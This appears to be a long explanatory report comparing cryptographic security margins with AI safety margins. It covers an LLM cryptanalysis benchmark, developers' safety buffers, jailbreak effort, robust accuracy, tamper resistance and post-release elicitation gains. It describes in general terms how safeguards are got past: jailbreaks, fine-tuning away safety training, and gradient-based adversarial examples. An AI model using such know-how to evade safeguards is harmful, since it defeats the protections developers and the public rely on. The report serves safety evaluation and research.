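Individual discoveries don't show how often models fail. Fluri and colleagues built CryptanalysisBench to measure this. The team includes Anthropic researchers and academic cryptographers, among them Orr Dunkelman, who co-wrote the 2010 attack on seven-round AES-128. The benchmark has 191 tasks, mostly losing entries from NIST competitions, in two tiers:

- Tier 1 contains 49 schemes with known practical attacks.
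- Tier 2 contains 142 schemes for which the team generally found no practical attack. Models attack the full version and up to three weakened ones, such as AES with four, five or six rounds.

Another challenge set contains seven widely used ciphers, including AES and ChaCha, each reduced to the largest number of rounds that researchers have attacked in theory but not in practice.

The model receives the scheme's source code and has two hours to write a program that breaks it. A separate program holds the secret key and answers only the queries that a real attacker could make. The benchmark then reruns the attack against fresh keys, and the model gets credit only if the attack works. Each model gets two attempts.

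| Model | Tier 1 schemes broken, of 49 | Tier 2 schemes broken in any version, of 142 | Success rate on full Tier 2 schemes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 | 61 | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 31 | 7.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 | 29 | 6.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 | 37 | 5.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 32 | 24 | 4.4% |

The last column is less alarming than it looks, because only two of the 14 full Tier 2 schemes that the five models broke between them had a design flaw. They broke ten of the others through programming errors in the reference code and two through gaps in the specification.

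One of those two is SpoC, a scheme that encrypts messages and detects tampering. Two models independently found that it skips a scrambling operation when the message is empty, which lets an attacker recover the whole key with two queries. Earlier public attacks had worked only on shortened versions of SpoC or a smaller variant. The new attack works on all 18 steps and would presumably work on 180, because it bypasses the scrambling. A margin counted in rounds therefore doesn't measure how exposed a cipher is to this kind of flaw.

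Models found it much harder to break schemes by ordinary cryptanalysis. Genuine attacks were fairly common on the easiest weakened versions, but models other than Mythos 5 found almost none on the hardest. Even Mythos 5 ran a general-purpose solver on four-round ChaCha that did not finish in time, although Aumasson's survey lists an attack on five rounds that takes only 2^16 time.

Another test used the signature scheme AIMer. Human researchers published an attack on its core in May 2026, after the models' stated training cutoffs. The attack can recover the secret from 11 samples. No model rediscovered the attack, and none succeeded with fewer than 25 samples.

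Mythos 5 broke more schemes when given 16 hours instead of two, reaching 47 in Tier 1 and 75 in Tier 2. In most of the newly solved tasks, it had found the weakness in the two-hour run but lacked the time to turn it into a working attack. Successive models have also improved quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke nine Tier 1 schemes, and Sonnet 5 broke 37.

The benchmark accepts only attacks that can be run, so it leaves out most of what erodes a cipher's margin. The July attack on seven-round AES, for example, would score zero. Fluri and colleagues hope to add theoretical attacks by having models formally prove that they work.

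Cryptographers disagree about these results. Fluri and colleagues call them an early snapshot and think AI attacks "may soon match, and in places exceed" the best published ones. Callas and Aumasson are less impressed, at least by the AES attack. In *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*, Schneier (2026) takes a middle position and calls the results early but definitely something to watch.

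On the evidence up to July, AI has made finding attacks faster and has allowed people without specialist training to do it. For the most heavily studied cipher, the improvement was still of the usual size.

### The undisclosed findings of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other US government bodies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". In its guidance, the NSA tells operators to remove several unapproved methods but does not say that anyone has broken them.

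Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, have always existed and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies intend to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. They did not name any algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

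Outsiders have tried to work out what the findings affect. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the NSA's wording that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than thought. These are public-key systems, which let two parties set up an encrypted connection or sign data without first sharing a secret. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collects other views. Schneier says a reliable source told him that one widely used curve of this type is broken, in the cryptographic sense of the word. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thinks people are reading too much into the advisories and calls the move a strategic priority, not an emergency.

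The official advice also suggests that the concern is with public-key systems, because the post-quantum standards it recommends replace those systems and not block ciphers. Moving to them would do little about a weakness in AES. But this is an inference from the remedy. The statements don't say whether any cipher built from rounds has become weaker, and they give no reason to change the margins of AES or ChaCha.

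Restrictions on research make the published record a less reliable guide to what attackers can do. Soghoian cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA has shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography. According to that report, the agency has proposed that researchers on any future work hold security clearances and show it their findings first. The public record on DES was similarly incomplete until Biham and Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, which IBM's designers already knew.

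## What could count as a safety margin for an AI system?

Cryptographers can track how fast the security margin of AES shrinks because they largely agree on what to count, but AI developers have no such agreement. They make several kinds of safety claim, and only some include a measure.

A margin needs a falsifiable claim, a measure of how close the best known attempt has come to refuting it, and a unit for the remaining distance. For AES-128, the claim is that no attack on all ten rounds meaningfully beats exhaustive search. The best known attack reaches seven rounds, and the margin is measured in rounds. An AI safety margin is likewise the distance between what the best known test or attack achieves against a system and the level at which a safety claim about that system fails.

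Many statements about AI safety don't meet this standard. No test could refute a company's statement that its model is "safe". A report that testers failed to get past a filter can be refuted, but it doesn't show how close they came.

Four measures from published practice could count as a safety margin for an AI system: the safety buffer in capability evaluations, the effort needed to get past a safeguard, a classifier's accuracy under attack, and the amount of retraining that an openly released model withstands.

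### Safety buffers in capability evaluations

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help build a biological weapon. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey of twelve companies' policies, finds that most compare the results with thresholds for dangerous capability. A safety buffer is the gap between the result that triggers action and the level the developer considers dangerous.

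Developers need this gap partly because models improve between tests. Tests can also understate a model's abilities, because results depend on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, extra computing time and further training that testers use to bring those abilities out. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) acknowledges that others "may put significantly more effort into eliciting capabilities" than the company puts into assessing risk. It makes an exception for AI research, where Google expects no one to put in much more effort than it does.

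Google's framework comes closest to describing an explicit buffer. It defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google sets an alert threshold "marginally earlier" than each level, to flag that a model might reach the level before the next full assessment. The buffer is therefore implicitly a length of time, which must be at least one assessment cycle.

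Google doesn't specify how large the buffer is. It may test more often or adjust the alert thresholds if progress suggests that "our safety buffer is no longer adequate". It may also update a threshold after a model has crossed it, if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable.

Version 3.1 of the framework, published in April 2026, also introduced lower thresholds called Tracked Capability Levels. These mark a lesser degree of harm, "significant but not severe", rather than providing a buffer. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the framework has five critical levels and two tracked ones, and that version 3.1 was still the newest edition in late September.

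Anthropic used to specify a numerical safety margin. The first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithmic efficiency. A factor of six is about 2.6 bits. A footnote in the current version (2026) uses a ninefold annual increase in effective compute as an example. At that rate, a sixfold buffer would last about ten months.

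Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024 because the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict how large the buffer should be. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal at the time but thought quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

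The current version, 3.4, took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it first in December. It recommends that developers provide "a strong argument" and sets no numerical buffer. If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, the developer should argue that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". Anthropic expects to meet this industry-wide recommendation but does not guarantee that it will.

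Some of Anthropic's thresholds still contain numbers. A model crosses the threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and looks set to accelerate further. Anthropic revised this threshold in April 2026 and again in July, when it clarified that steady progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The company concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Each revision makes it harder to compare a model's distance from the threshold with that of earlier models.

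Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) states its main claims as probabilities but gives no figures. For example, it describes models as "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities" and the expected harm from known misalignment as "low". NIST similarly rated the AES finalists' security margins "high" or "adequate", but it could print a count of rounds next to each rating.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two main thresholds, High and Critical. Under it, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At Critical, the same requirement also applies during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release the model.

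This wording dates from April 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI added a separate document for legal requirements, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, but said the older framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company announced a rewrite in August. On 1 September it was still using the existing thresholds. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified the company's Astra model as Critical in cybersecurity, the first model to reach that level. This means that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

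OpenAI sometimes acts before a model has clearly crossed a threshold. In June 2025 it set out stronger safeguards as its models approached the High threshold in biology, and in August 2026 it paused work on Astra because the model might have reached Critical. A buffer should work this way, but the quoted rules don't specify how close a model has to come before the company acts.

All three companies now rely partly on written arguments about risk. Once a model reaches a critical level, Google requires a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risks are acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls such arguments an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those used in aviation or nuclear power. A safety case can use a margin as evidence, but is not itself measured in any unit.

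The developer also chooses the threshold, runs most of the tests and decides what the results mean. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of the latest version of Google's framework, argues that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. A cipher's key length fixes its security claim, and anyone with the specification can try to refute that claim.

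A safety buffer has failed if a model has the dangerous ability while its test results are still below the trigger. The nearest equivalent to a reduced-round attack is a model completing only one stage of the dangerous task, or completing all of it with an expert's help on the hardest steps.

### The effort a safeguard costs an attacker

A safeguard is a measure meant to stop people from using a model for harm, such as training it to refuse or filtering its inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is a method of getting past a safeguard. The obvious measure of a safeguard's strength is how many hours of expert work, or how much money, it takes to find a jailbreak. A developer could claim, for instance, that finding one takes at least 100 hours, and the claim would be disproved if somebody found one faster.

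The number of hours an attacker needs to find a jailbreak is the closest AI counterpart to the complexity of an attack on a cipher, but hours are a less precise unit than encryptions. An estimate in hours has to specify the attacker's skill and access, and whether success means one harmful answer or reliable help with a whole project. It also has to specify whether every attacker must do the work, because one person can find a jailbreak and share it, whereas an attack on AES has to be repeated for every new key. If 1,000 people use a jailbreak that took 100 hours to find, the work averages six minutes per person.

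The frameworks describe this effort in words. Anthropic wants a strong case that safeguards are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". For more dangerous capabilities, it wants even well-resourced teams to be unlikely to succeed reliably. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on OpenAI's 2025 rules, approves of the direction of the rules' safeguards against misuse but finds it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

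Google considers how often a model refuses harmful requests, how well it resists jailbreaks, and whether other public models with similar abilities have weaker safeguards. If they do, releasing one more model adds less risk. A safeguard can therefore pass partly because a competitor's is worse, whereas a cipher's margin doesn't depend on how strong other ciphers are.

Anthropic has also used a relative measure. In February 2026 it set itself the goal of finding jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. The programme pays hundreds of outsiders for what they find. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met the goal in October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run on its biological weapons filters between April and September. This comparison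 ranks two groups of attackers but doesn't measure how much effort either needs to find a jailbreak. Still, an estimate of that effort is more credible if it comes from a stronger attacker.

Testers can imitate a reduced-round attack by switching off some layers of protection and measuring how long the rest hold out.

### Robust accuracy

A classifier sorts inputs into categories, such as harmful and harmless requests. Its ordinary accuracy is the share of inputs it gets right. Its robust accuracy is the share it still gets right when an attacker makes the most damaging change to each input that a fixed rule allows. For images, the rule often limits how much each colour value may change, for example to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

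Suppose a classifier recognises 90 out of 100 unaltered pictures, and an attack finds permitted changes that fool it on 40 of those 90. Its measured robust accuracy is 50%. The true figure may be lower, because a better attack might fool it on more pictures. Likewise, the best known attack on a cipher gives only an upper limit on the cipher's strength. For some classifiers, researchers can also prove a minimum robust accuracy, but nobody has a comparable proof for the security of AES.

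The researchers who propose a defence usually set the claim, often using a shared benchmark's rule for how much an attacker may change the input. The claim fails when a new attack within that rule pushes robust accuracy below the published figure. An attack that needs larger changes than the rule allows is equivalent to an attack on a cipher with fewer rounds than the standard specifies. If the rule allows changes of up to 8 steps and the best attack needs 12 to break the claim, the margin is 4 steps.

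This works less well for text. Two requests can mean the same thing without sharing a word, so it is hard to define which changes an attacker may make. A high percentage of blocked requests can also be misleading, because an attacker may need only one success. If a filter stops 99% of altered requests and each attempt is independent, an attacker gets through after about 100 tries on average.

### Tamper resistance

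Some developers release a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone can then run the model without the developer's filters and train it further. Google warns that this may let people remove any safeguards trained into the model. Tamper resistance is how much further training a model can undergo before it again provides the harmful help those safeguards were meant to prevent.

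Researchers can measure the training needed to break a safeguard by counting steps or examples. In each step, the attacker adjusts the model's weights once, using a batch of examples. A thousand steps use 16,000 examples with batches of 16 but 64,000 with batches of 64, so a claim about steps alone is incomplete. The size of each adjustment matters too. To make a useful claim, researchers need to cover a range of these settings and define how much of the harmful ability has to return before they count the safeguard as broken.

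The developer or the researchers behind the method claim that the safeguard will withstand a stated amount of training, and the claim fails if the ability returns within that amount. An attack that needs more training is equivalent to a reduced-round attack, since it succeeds only on an easier version of the problem. A natural baseline is the amount of training needed to teach the same ability to a similar model that never had it. An attacker who can't find a weakness in the safeguard can still teach the ability this way, just as an attacker who can't find a weakness in a cipher can still use exhaustive search.

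### The four margins beside a cipher's

| Margin | Unit | Who sets the claim | What "broken" means | Counterpart of attacking fewer rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher security margin | rounds | designers and standards bodies | an attack on every round beats exhaustive search | the original case, such as seven of ten rounds of AES-128 |
| Safety buffer | none agreed; Anthropic once used effective compute, and Google implies time | the developer | the model has the dangerous ability, but its test results are below the trigger | the model completes part of the task, or needs expert help |
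| Attacker effort | expert hours or money | the developer, if it gives a figure | somebody gets past the safeguard for less | testers get past it with some layers switched off |
| Robust accuracy | percentage of inputs, for a fixed limit on changes | usually the researchers who propose the defence | accuracy under attack falls below the published figure | the attack needs larger changes than the rule permits |
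| Tamper resistance | training steps or amount of data | the developer or the researchers behind the method | the harmful ability returns within the stated training | the attack needs more training than the claim covers |

In the last two rows, the test gives the attacker more freedom and leaves the defence intact. Cryptographers do something similar when they study related-key attacks.

### Ten hours against a hundred

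Converting all these units into bits would make them look like cipher figures. Suppose an expert needs ten hours to get past one safeguard and a hundred to get past another. The second takes ten times as much work, so it is log₂(10), or about 3.3, bits stronger. The difference in bits is the same if the work is measured in money and the expert charges a fixed hourly rate.

Only the difference has a clear meaning, because the number of bits depends on the unit of time. Ten hours is 3.3 bits if counted in hours but 9.2 bits if counted in minutes. Cryptographers avoid most of this problem by counting encryptions.

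The conversion may also be misleading about how protection grows. An extra round can multiply the work needed to break a cipher, but AI safeguards may not add protection this way, particularly if the attacker can defeat them one at a time.

Suppose an attacker can defeat each layer separately in ten hours. Two layers then take 20 hours, one bit more than a single layer, and ten layers take 100 hours, 3.3 bits more. If each extra layer multiplied the work by ten instead, two layers would be enough to reach 100 hours, and ten would take ten billion hours, or more than a million years.

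## Do the margins in capability evaluations shrink after a model is released?

A capability evaluation records the best performance testers got from a model, so the result is a lower bound on what the model can do. Anthropic conceded in its 2023 policy that nobody could yet establish an upper bound. If someone later gets better performance from the same model by using better tools or more computing time, the lower bound rises and the margin shrinks.

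Suppose a developer treats a score of 50% on some test as dangerous, and its model scores 20%, which leaves a margin of 30 points. A year later, better software around the model raises the score to 35%, halving the margin even though the model itself has not changed. Among AI safety margins, this is the closest match to the margin of AES, a cipher that stays the same while attacks on it improve.

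The comparison with ciphers is weaker when elicitation includes further training, because that changes the model's weights. But this training usually takes so little compute compared with the original training that it is reasonable to treat the result as the same model.

### Gains expressed as training compute

Techniques for improving a finished model raise scores on different tests, which makes them hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted the improvements into training compute, the amount of calculation it takes to train a model. They calculate what they call the compute-equivalent gain in four steps:

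1. Test a model without the technique.
2. Test it again with the technique.
3. Estimate how much compute it would take to train a model that reaches the higher score without the technique.
4. Divide that figure by the compute used to train the original model.

In one example, a model writes 100 answers to a maths problem, and a second copy, trained to recognise correct answers, picks the best. A small version of GPT-3 using this technique beat a version that had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain, measured in training compute, was more than 26-fold.

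Most of the techniques examined had gains above 5, and some above 20. Preparing a model to use one typically took less than 1% of the original training compute, although some techniques made the model far more expensive to run.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to use a web browser | over 13 on factual questions | unchanged |
| Asking it to reason step by step | over 9 on many tests | 10 times |
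| Software that lets it plan, act and learn from mistakes | over 10 on programming | about 80 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers | over 26 on maths | 200 times |
| Further training on carefully cleaned scientific text | about 5 on science, over 67 on maths | unchanged |
| Training it to follow instructions | over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other language tests | unchanged |

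These figures are much less reliable than they look, because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took their results from papers by researchers who had reason to choose tests that favoured their own techniques. The figure of 3,900 comes from a test of exactly what the training was designed to improve.

Converting improvements into equivalent training compute can also exaggerate them. If extra training compute barely raises the score on a particular test, even a modest improvement from a technique converts to an enormous compute gain. One calculation gave a 1.2 million-fold gain on a maths test, and Davidson and colleagues consider some of these estimates implausible. Many of the larger models in their comparisons had also received too little training for their size, which made them easier to beat. Davidson and colleagues found a much lower gain from step-by-step reasoning when they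 recalculated it with other models.

The gains probably don't multiply either. Davidson and colleagues suspect diminishing returns when several techniques target the same task, but they had too little data to check. They have little confidence in any single estimate and conclude only that cheap techniques can match a tenfold to hundredfold increase in training compute, at least on some tasks.

### METR's experiments

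METR (2024), a non-profit that tests AI models, measured such gains directly. It ran GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy tasks, such as fixing a server or building a simple website. A scaffold let the model use tools and take one step at a time.

With the same basic scaffold, the raw version of GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of the tasks and the June 2023 version on 30%. This gain came from OpenAI's further training, and METR found it comparable to the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. METR then improved the prompts and tools, and trained another model to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. The score rose to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

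The smaller gain is the better guide to what happens after release, because OpenAI had done part of its training before it first released GPT-4, and a developer that tested only the raw model would make an avoidable mistake. METR tentatively concluded that a model is hard to improve dramatically once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent. But METR still expected substantial room for improvement, because it had left out several obvious techniques and could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's service.

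Two years later, METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested whether newer models would perform better with commercial scaffolds than with METR's own general-purpose ones. The commercial scaffolds were Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which the companies had optimised for their own models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks at which the model succeeds half the time.

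Neither Claude Code nor Codex gave a significant improvement. METR recalculated the results on many random resamples of the data. Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code in 50.7% of them, about what chance would give, and GPT-5 did better with Codex in only 14.5%. Raising the token budget for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million barely changed its time horizon either.

Some users doubt this. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a forum post, attributes much of the recent improvement in real work to Claude Code and Codex and criticises METR for not testing models inside them. METR replied in the comments that it had tested models this way. Both sides could be right, because people mostly use these products interactively and correct the model as it works, whereas METR's tasks give it no human help. In some runs, GPT-5 with Codex ended by offering further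 help, although there was no user to respond.

The measurements are also too imprecise to rule out a moderate gain. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Comparing two scaffolds on the same tasks should be more precise, because much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. Still, METR's results are better evidence against a huge gain than against a gain of, say, 30%.

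### The same model with a larger budget

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found much larger gains in cybersecurity. Its *More compute, more capability* reports time horizons for an 80% success rate, a stricter standard than METR's. One unnamed recent model had a horizon of about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task and about four hours with 50 million. For the best models, the same increase in budget raised the horizon from roughly two hours to 14. The 14-hour figure may be an extrapolation, since AISI says elsewhere that the longest task in this set takes a human 12 hours.

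A small token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, because models need more tokens for tasks that would take a human longer. AISI built a simulated network attack that it estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

Large token budgets are not expensive. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* puts the average cost of a run at the 50-million-token limit at around $10 and the maximum below $60. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models gained less from the extra budget than newer ones.

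Outside cybersecurity, the gains vary widely. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, far more tokens than published tests typically use and let them submit answers repeatedly. Compared with results at typical budgets, success rates rose by about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, and on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic subjects. They rose by only 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, and barely changed on HealthBench, a medical test.

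The starting budget explains part of this difference. Published programming tests already allow up to about 16 million tokens, while Humanity's Last Exam typically allows 64,000. When AISI instead measured the increase from 1 million to 10 million tokens, programming scores rose by about 25%. HealthBench also had a small starting budget, but all six models stopped improving before reaching it. AISI thinks extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program.

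Some of these gains would be hard to get in practice. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its answers was correct, and in half the runs they told the model whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied greatly between models.

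The table gives the main results for models tested in two ways. Release dates come from McFadyen and colleagues, except for GPT-4, where the interval starts with the June 2023 version.

| Model | Test | Standard set-up | Stronger set-up | Time from release to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | METR's 195 agent tasks | 30% | 38%, better scaffold | 9 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | METR's time horizon | METR's scaffold | no significant change with Claude Code | 3 months |
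| GPT-5 | METR's time horizon | METR's scaffold | no significant change with Codex | 6 months |
| unnamed recent model | AISI's cyber tasks, 80% horizon | about 40 minutes | about 4 hours, 20 times the tokens | not given |
| six models, average | FrontierMath | 1 million tokens | 11.7 points higher, 10 million tokens | 3 to 13 months |
| six models, average | Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 tokens | 11.9 points higher, 5 million tokens | 3 to 13 months |
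| six models, average | SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million tokens | 0.3 points higher, 30 million tokens | 3 to 13 months |

Most of these comparisons don't show what changed over time. McFadyen and colleagues took both scores from the same long runs, so a tester with a larger budget could have found the higher score on the day of release. The results show how much a test with a small budget can miss. Attacks on ciphers are similar, since the Möbius bridge would have worked in 2001 if anyone had thought of it.

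### Would a sixfold buffer have been enough?

Anthropic's 2023 policy is the obvious one to test against these measurements, because it set a buffer of six times the effective compute. Anthropic said the buffer was mainly meant to let training continue safely during evaluations. The company planned to test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, so a model that fell just short of the trigger at one test could grow almost fourfold before the next. That would leave a factor of only 6/4 = 1.5 for everything else, including better elicitation.

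Most of the gains that Davidson and colleagues found are large enough to use up the full factor of six, but only if testers had not already accounted for them. The policy counted a model as dangerous if further training and other techniques could make it dangerous for less than 1% of its training cost, so testers who followed it should have applied the known techniques before measuring the distance to the threshold. Only techniques invented later, or ones the testers had used badly, would then reduce the buffer.

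METR's experiment on GPT-4 gives a rough figure for that remaining gain. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 took about ten times as much compute to train as GPT-3.5. METR judged the improvement from one to the other comparable to the 26 points that GPT-4 gained from OpenAI's further training. If the score rises steadily with each doubling of compute, METR's own eight points were worth

10^(8/26) ≈ 2,

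or about twice the training compute. That fits within a sixfold buffer but not within a factor of 1.5.

Anthropic's own informal estimate in October 2024 was that techniques applied after the main training were adding a factor of three a year. At that rate, a sixfold buffer lasts log 6 / log 3 ≈ 1.6 years, or about 20 months. The remaining factor of 1.5 would last four to five months, longer than the three-month interval between tests in the 2023 policy but shorter than the six-month interval that replaced it.

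AISI's results are harder to convert. The increase from 40 minutes to four hours is a factor of six, or about 2.6 doublings. AISI estimated that the best models' horizons on these tasks had been doubling every 4.7 months with 2.5 million tokens, so the larger token budget raised horizons by about as much as 12 months of new models. Effective compute grows ninefold a year in Anthropic's current example and 35-fold a year in the company's 2024 estimate. At either rate, a year's progress would exceed a sixfold buffer.

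| Source of the gain | Approximate equivalent in compute | Share of a sixfold buffer used |
|---|---|---|
| One technique surveyed by Davidson and colleagues | usually over 5×, sometimes over 20× | about 90% or more, if testers had not already applied it |
| OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 | 10× | all, if testers had used the raw model |
| METR's improved scaffold for GPT-4 | 2× | two-fifths |
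| A year of better techniques, by Anthropic's estimate | 3× | three-fifths |
| 20 times as many tokens on AISI's cyber tasks | 9× to 35× | all |

The shares are on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling uses the same share. The conversions are crude, particularly the last one, which assumes that progress in cybersecurity keeps pace with effective compute. They suggest that a sixfold buffer would probably have covered the gains from better scaffolding for a model that its developer had already tested well, but would not have covered the gains missed by a cybersecurity test that stopped at 2.5 million tokens.

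Nobody can say whether the buffer worked in practice, because Anthropic did not design all its tests to show whether it did. In October 2024, the company replaced the figure with a requirement to match the effort expected of attackers and to make informal forecasts of future gains.

### Retesting and allowances

A developer can find out whether a margin has shrunk by testing the model again. Anthropic's first policy required testing every three months, even if effective compute had not grown fourfold, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Anthropic changed the interval to six months in October 2024 because the shorter one had pushed teams to test frequently instead of more thoroughly. It used fixed intervals because it had no way to measure the improvements directly.

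Under the current version of the policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, which must include capability evaluations for all its publicly deployed models. Rerunning an older model's tests with newer techniques would reveal a loss of margin, but the policy does not explicitly require Anthropic to do this.

Retesting shows when a margin has shrunk but doesn't restore it. Under the 2023 policy, if Anthropic discovered that a deployed model could pass tests it had earlier failed, it would stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. It expected the buffer to make a complete withdrawal unnecessary in most cases. A company can also add safeguards to a model that it runs on its own computers, but it can't restrict access or add safeguards once the weights have been stolen or released to the public.

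Developers can reduce the loss in advance by testing more aggressively. Under the October 2024 policy, testers had to assume that attackers might bypass safeguards or steal the weights. They therefore had to test versions without safety training, because refusals might otherwise hide an ability. At a minimum, they had to train the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often. Developers can also afford larger token budgets. At AISI's average cost of $10 per run, five runs on each of the 71 cybersecurity tasks in McFadyen and colleagues' paper would cost about $3,550 per model.

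However, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raises the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so small gains beyond that point require exponentially more tokens. AISI is trying to predict performance at large budgets from runs with smaller ones.

Another option is to make the threshold easier to reach. Anthropic did this in 2023, according to Davidson and colleagues. It counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and the threshold as reached if the model passed half the tasks. Its October 2024 policy also included some headroom for what a customer or thief might achieve with the model in the following months, but Anthropic admitted that these gains were very difficult to estimate. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Eli and Joel tried to forecast them as compute-equivalent gains, but they warn that their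 work contains a lot of guesswork, some of it poorly justified.

Developers would need less headroom if gains on a given model levelled off. METR's results with Claude Code and Codex suggest that they do, as do the HealthBench scores. Davidson and colleagues also thought some techniques, such as submitting the most common of many answers, gave one-time gains, because there may be no much better way to choose. The evidence in cybersecurity is mixed. All ten models that McFadyen and colleagues compared on AISI's set of 71 tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. On the simulated network attack, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had stopped earlier, apparently because the task was beyond it, and Claude Mythos Preview had levelled off at a high but not perfect score. Developers therefore can't assume that a model has reached its limit without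 checking in the relevant domain.

### New models move faster than old ones improve

A developer's distance from a danger threshold also shrinks when it releases a more capable model. This differs from erosion because the new model is a separate system with its own margin, just as an attack on Serpent does not reduce the margin of AES. The older model's margin may be unchanged.

In most of these measurements, new models have brought faster change than improvements to existing ones. Anthropic estimated an annual gain of 35 times for 2018 to 2024 by multiplying 4.2 for training compute, 2.8 for more efficient algorithms and 3 for techniques applied after training. Only the last factor can improve an existing model. Without it, new models would still gain a factor of about 12 a year.

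The two processes reinforce each other, because newer models make better use of large budgets. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A developer that keeps using the same small budget will therefore underestimate both what its latest model can do and how fast its models are approaching a threshold.

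A fixed token budget at least lets evaluators compare models, until the models become too good for the test. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in AISI's set, even with only 2.5 million tokens, so AISI could no longer tell how much longer a task would have to be before they started to fail.

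## Do the margins of AI defences and safeguards shrink as testing improves?

Evaluators seldom retest an old language model with better methods, so nobody can follow one capability margin for long. The record is longer for image classifiers. Since 2017, researchers have repeatedly attacked the same classifiers under fixed rules and published the results. A few defences lost only a few percentage points of their claimed robustness over several years, but many lost most of it the first time somebody attacked them competently.

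### How researchers measure robustness

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. In a picture, the change can be too faint for a person to notice.

Most attacks follow a gradient. A classifier gives every possible label a score, and an attacker who has the classifier's weights can calculate how a small change to each pixel would shift those scores. The attacker changes the picture slightly in the most damaging direction, recalculates and repeats, keeping the total change within the permitted limit. The standard version is projected gradient descent (PGD). It can get stuck, so attackers usually restart it from several random points. Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack.

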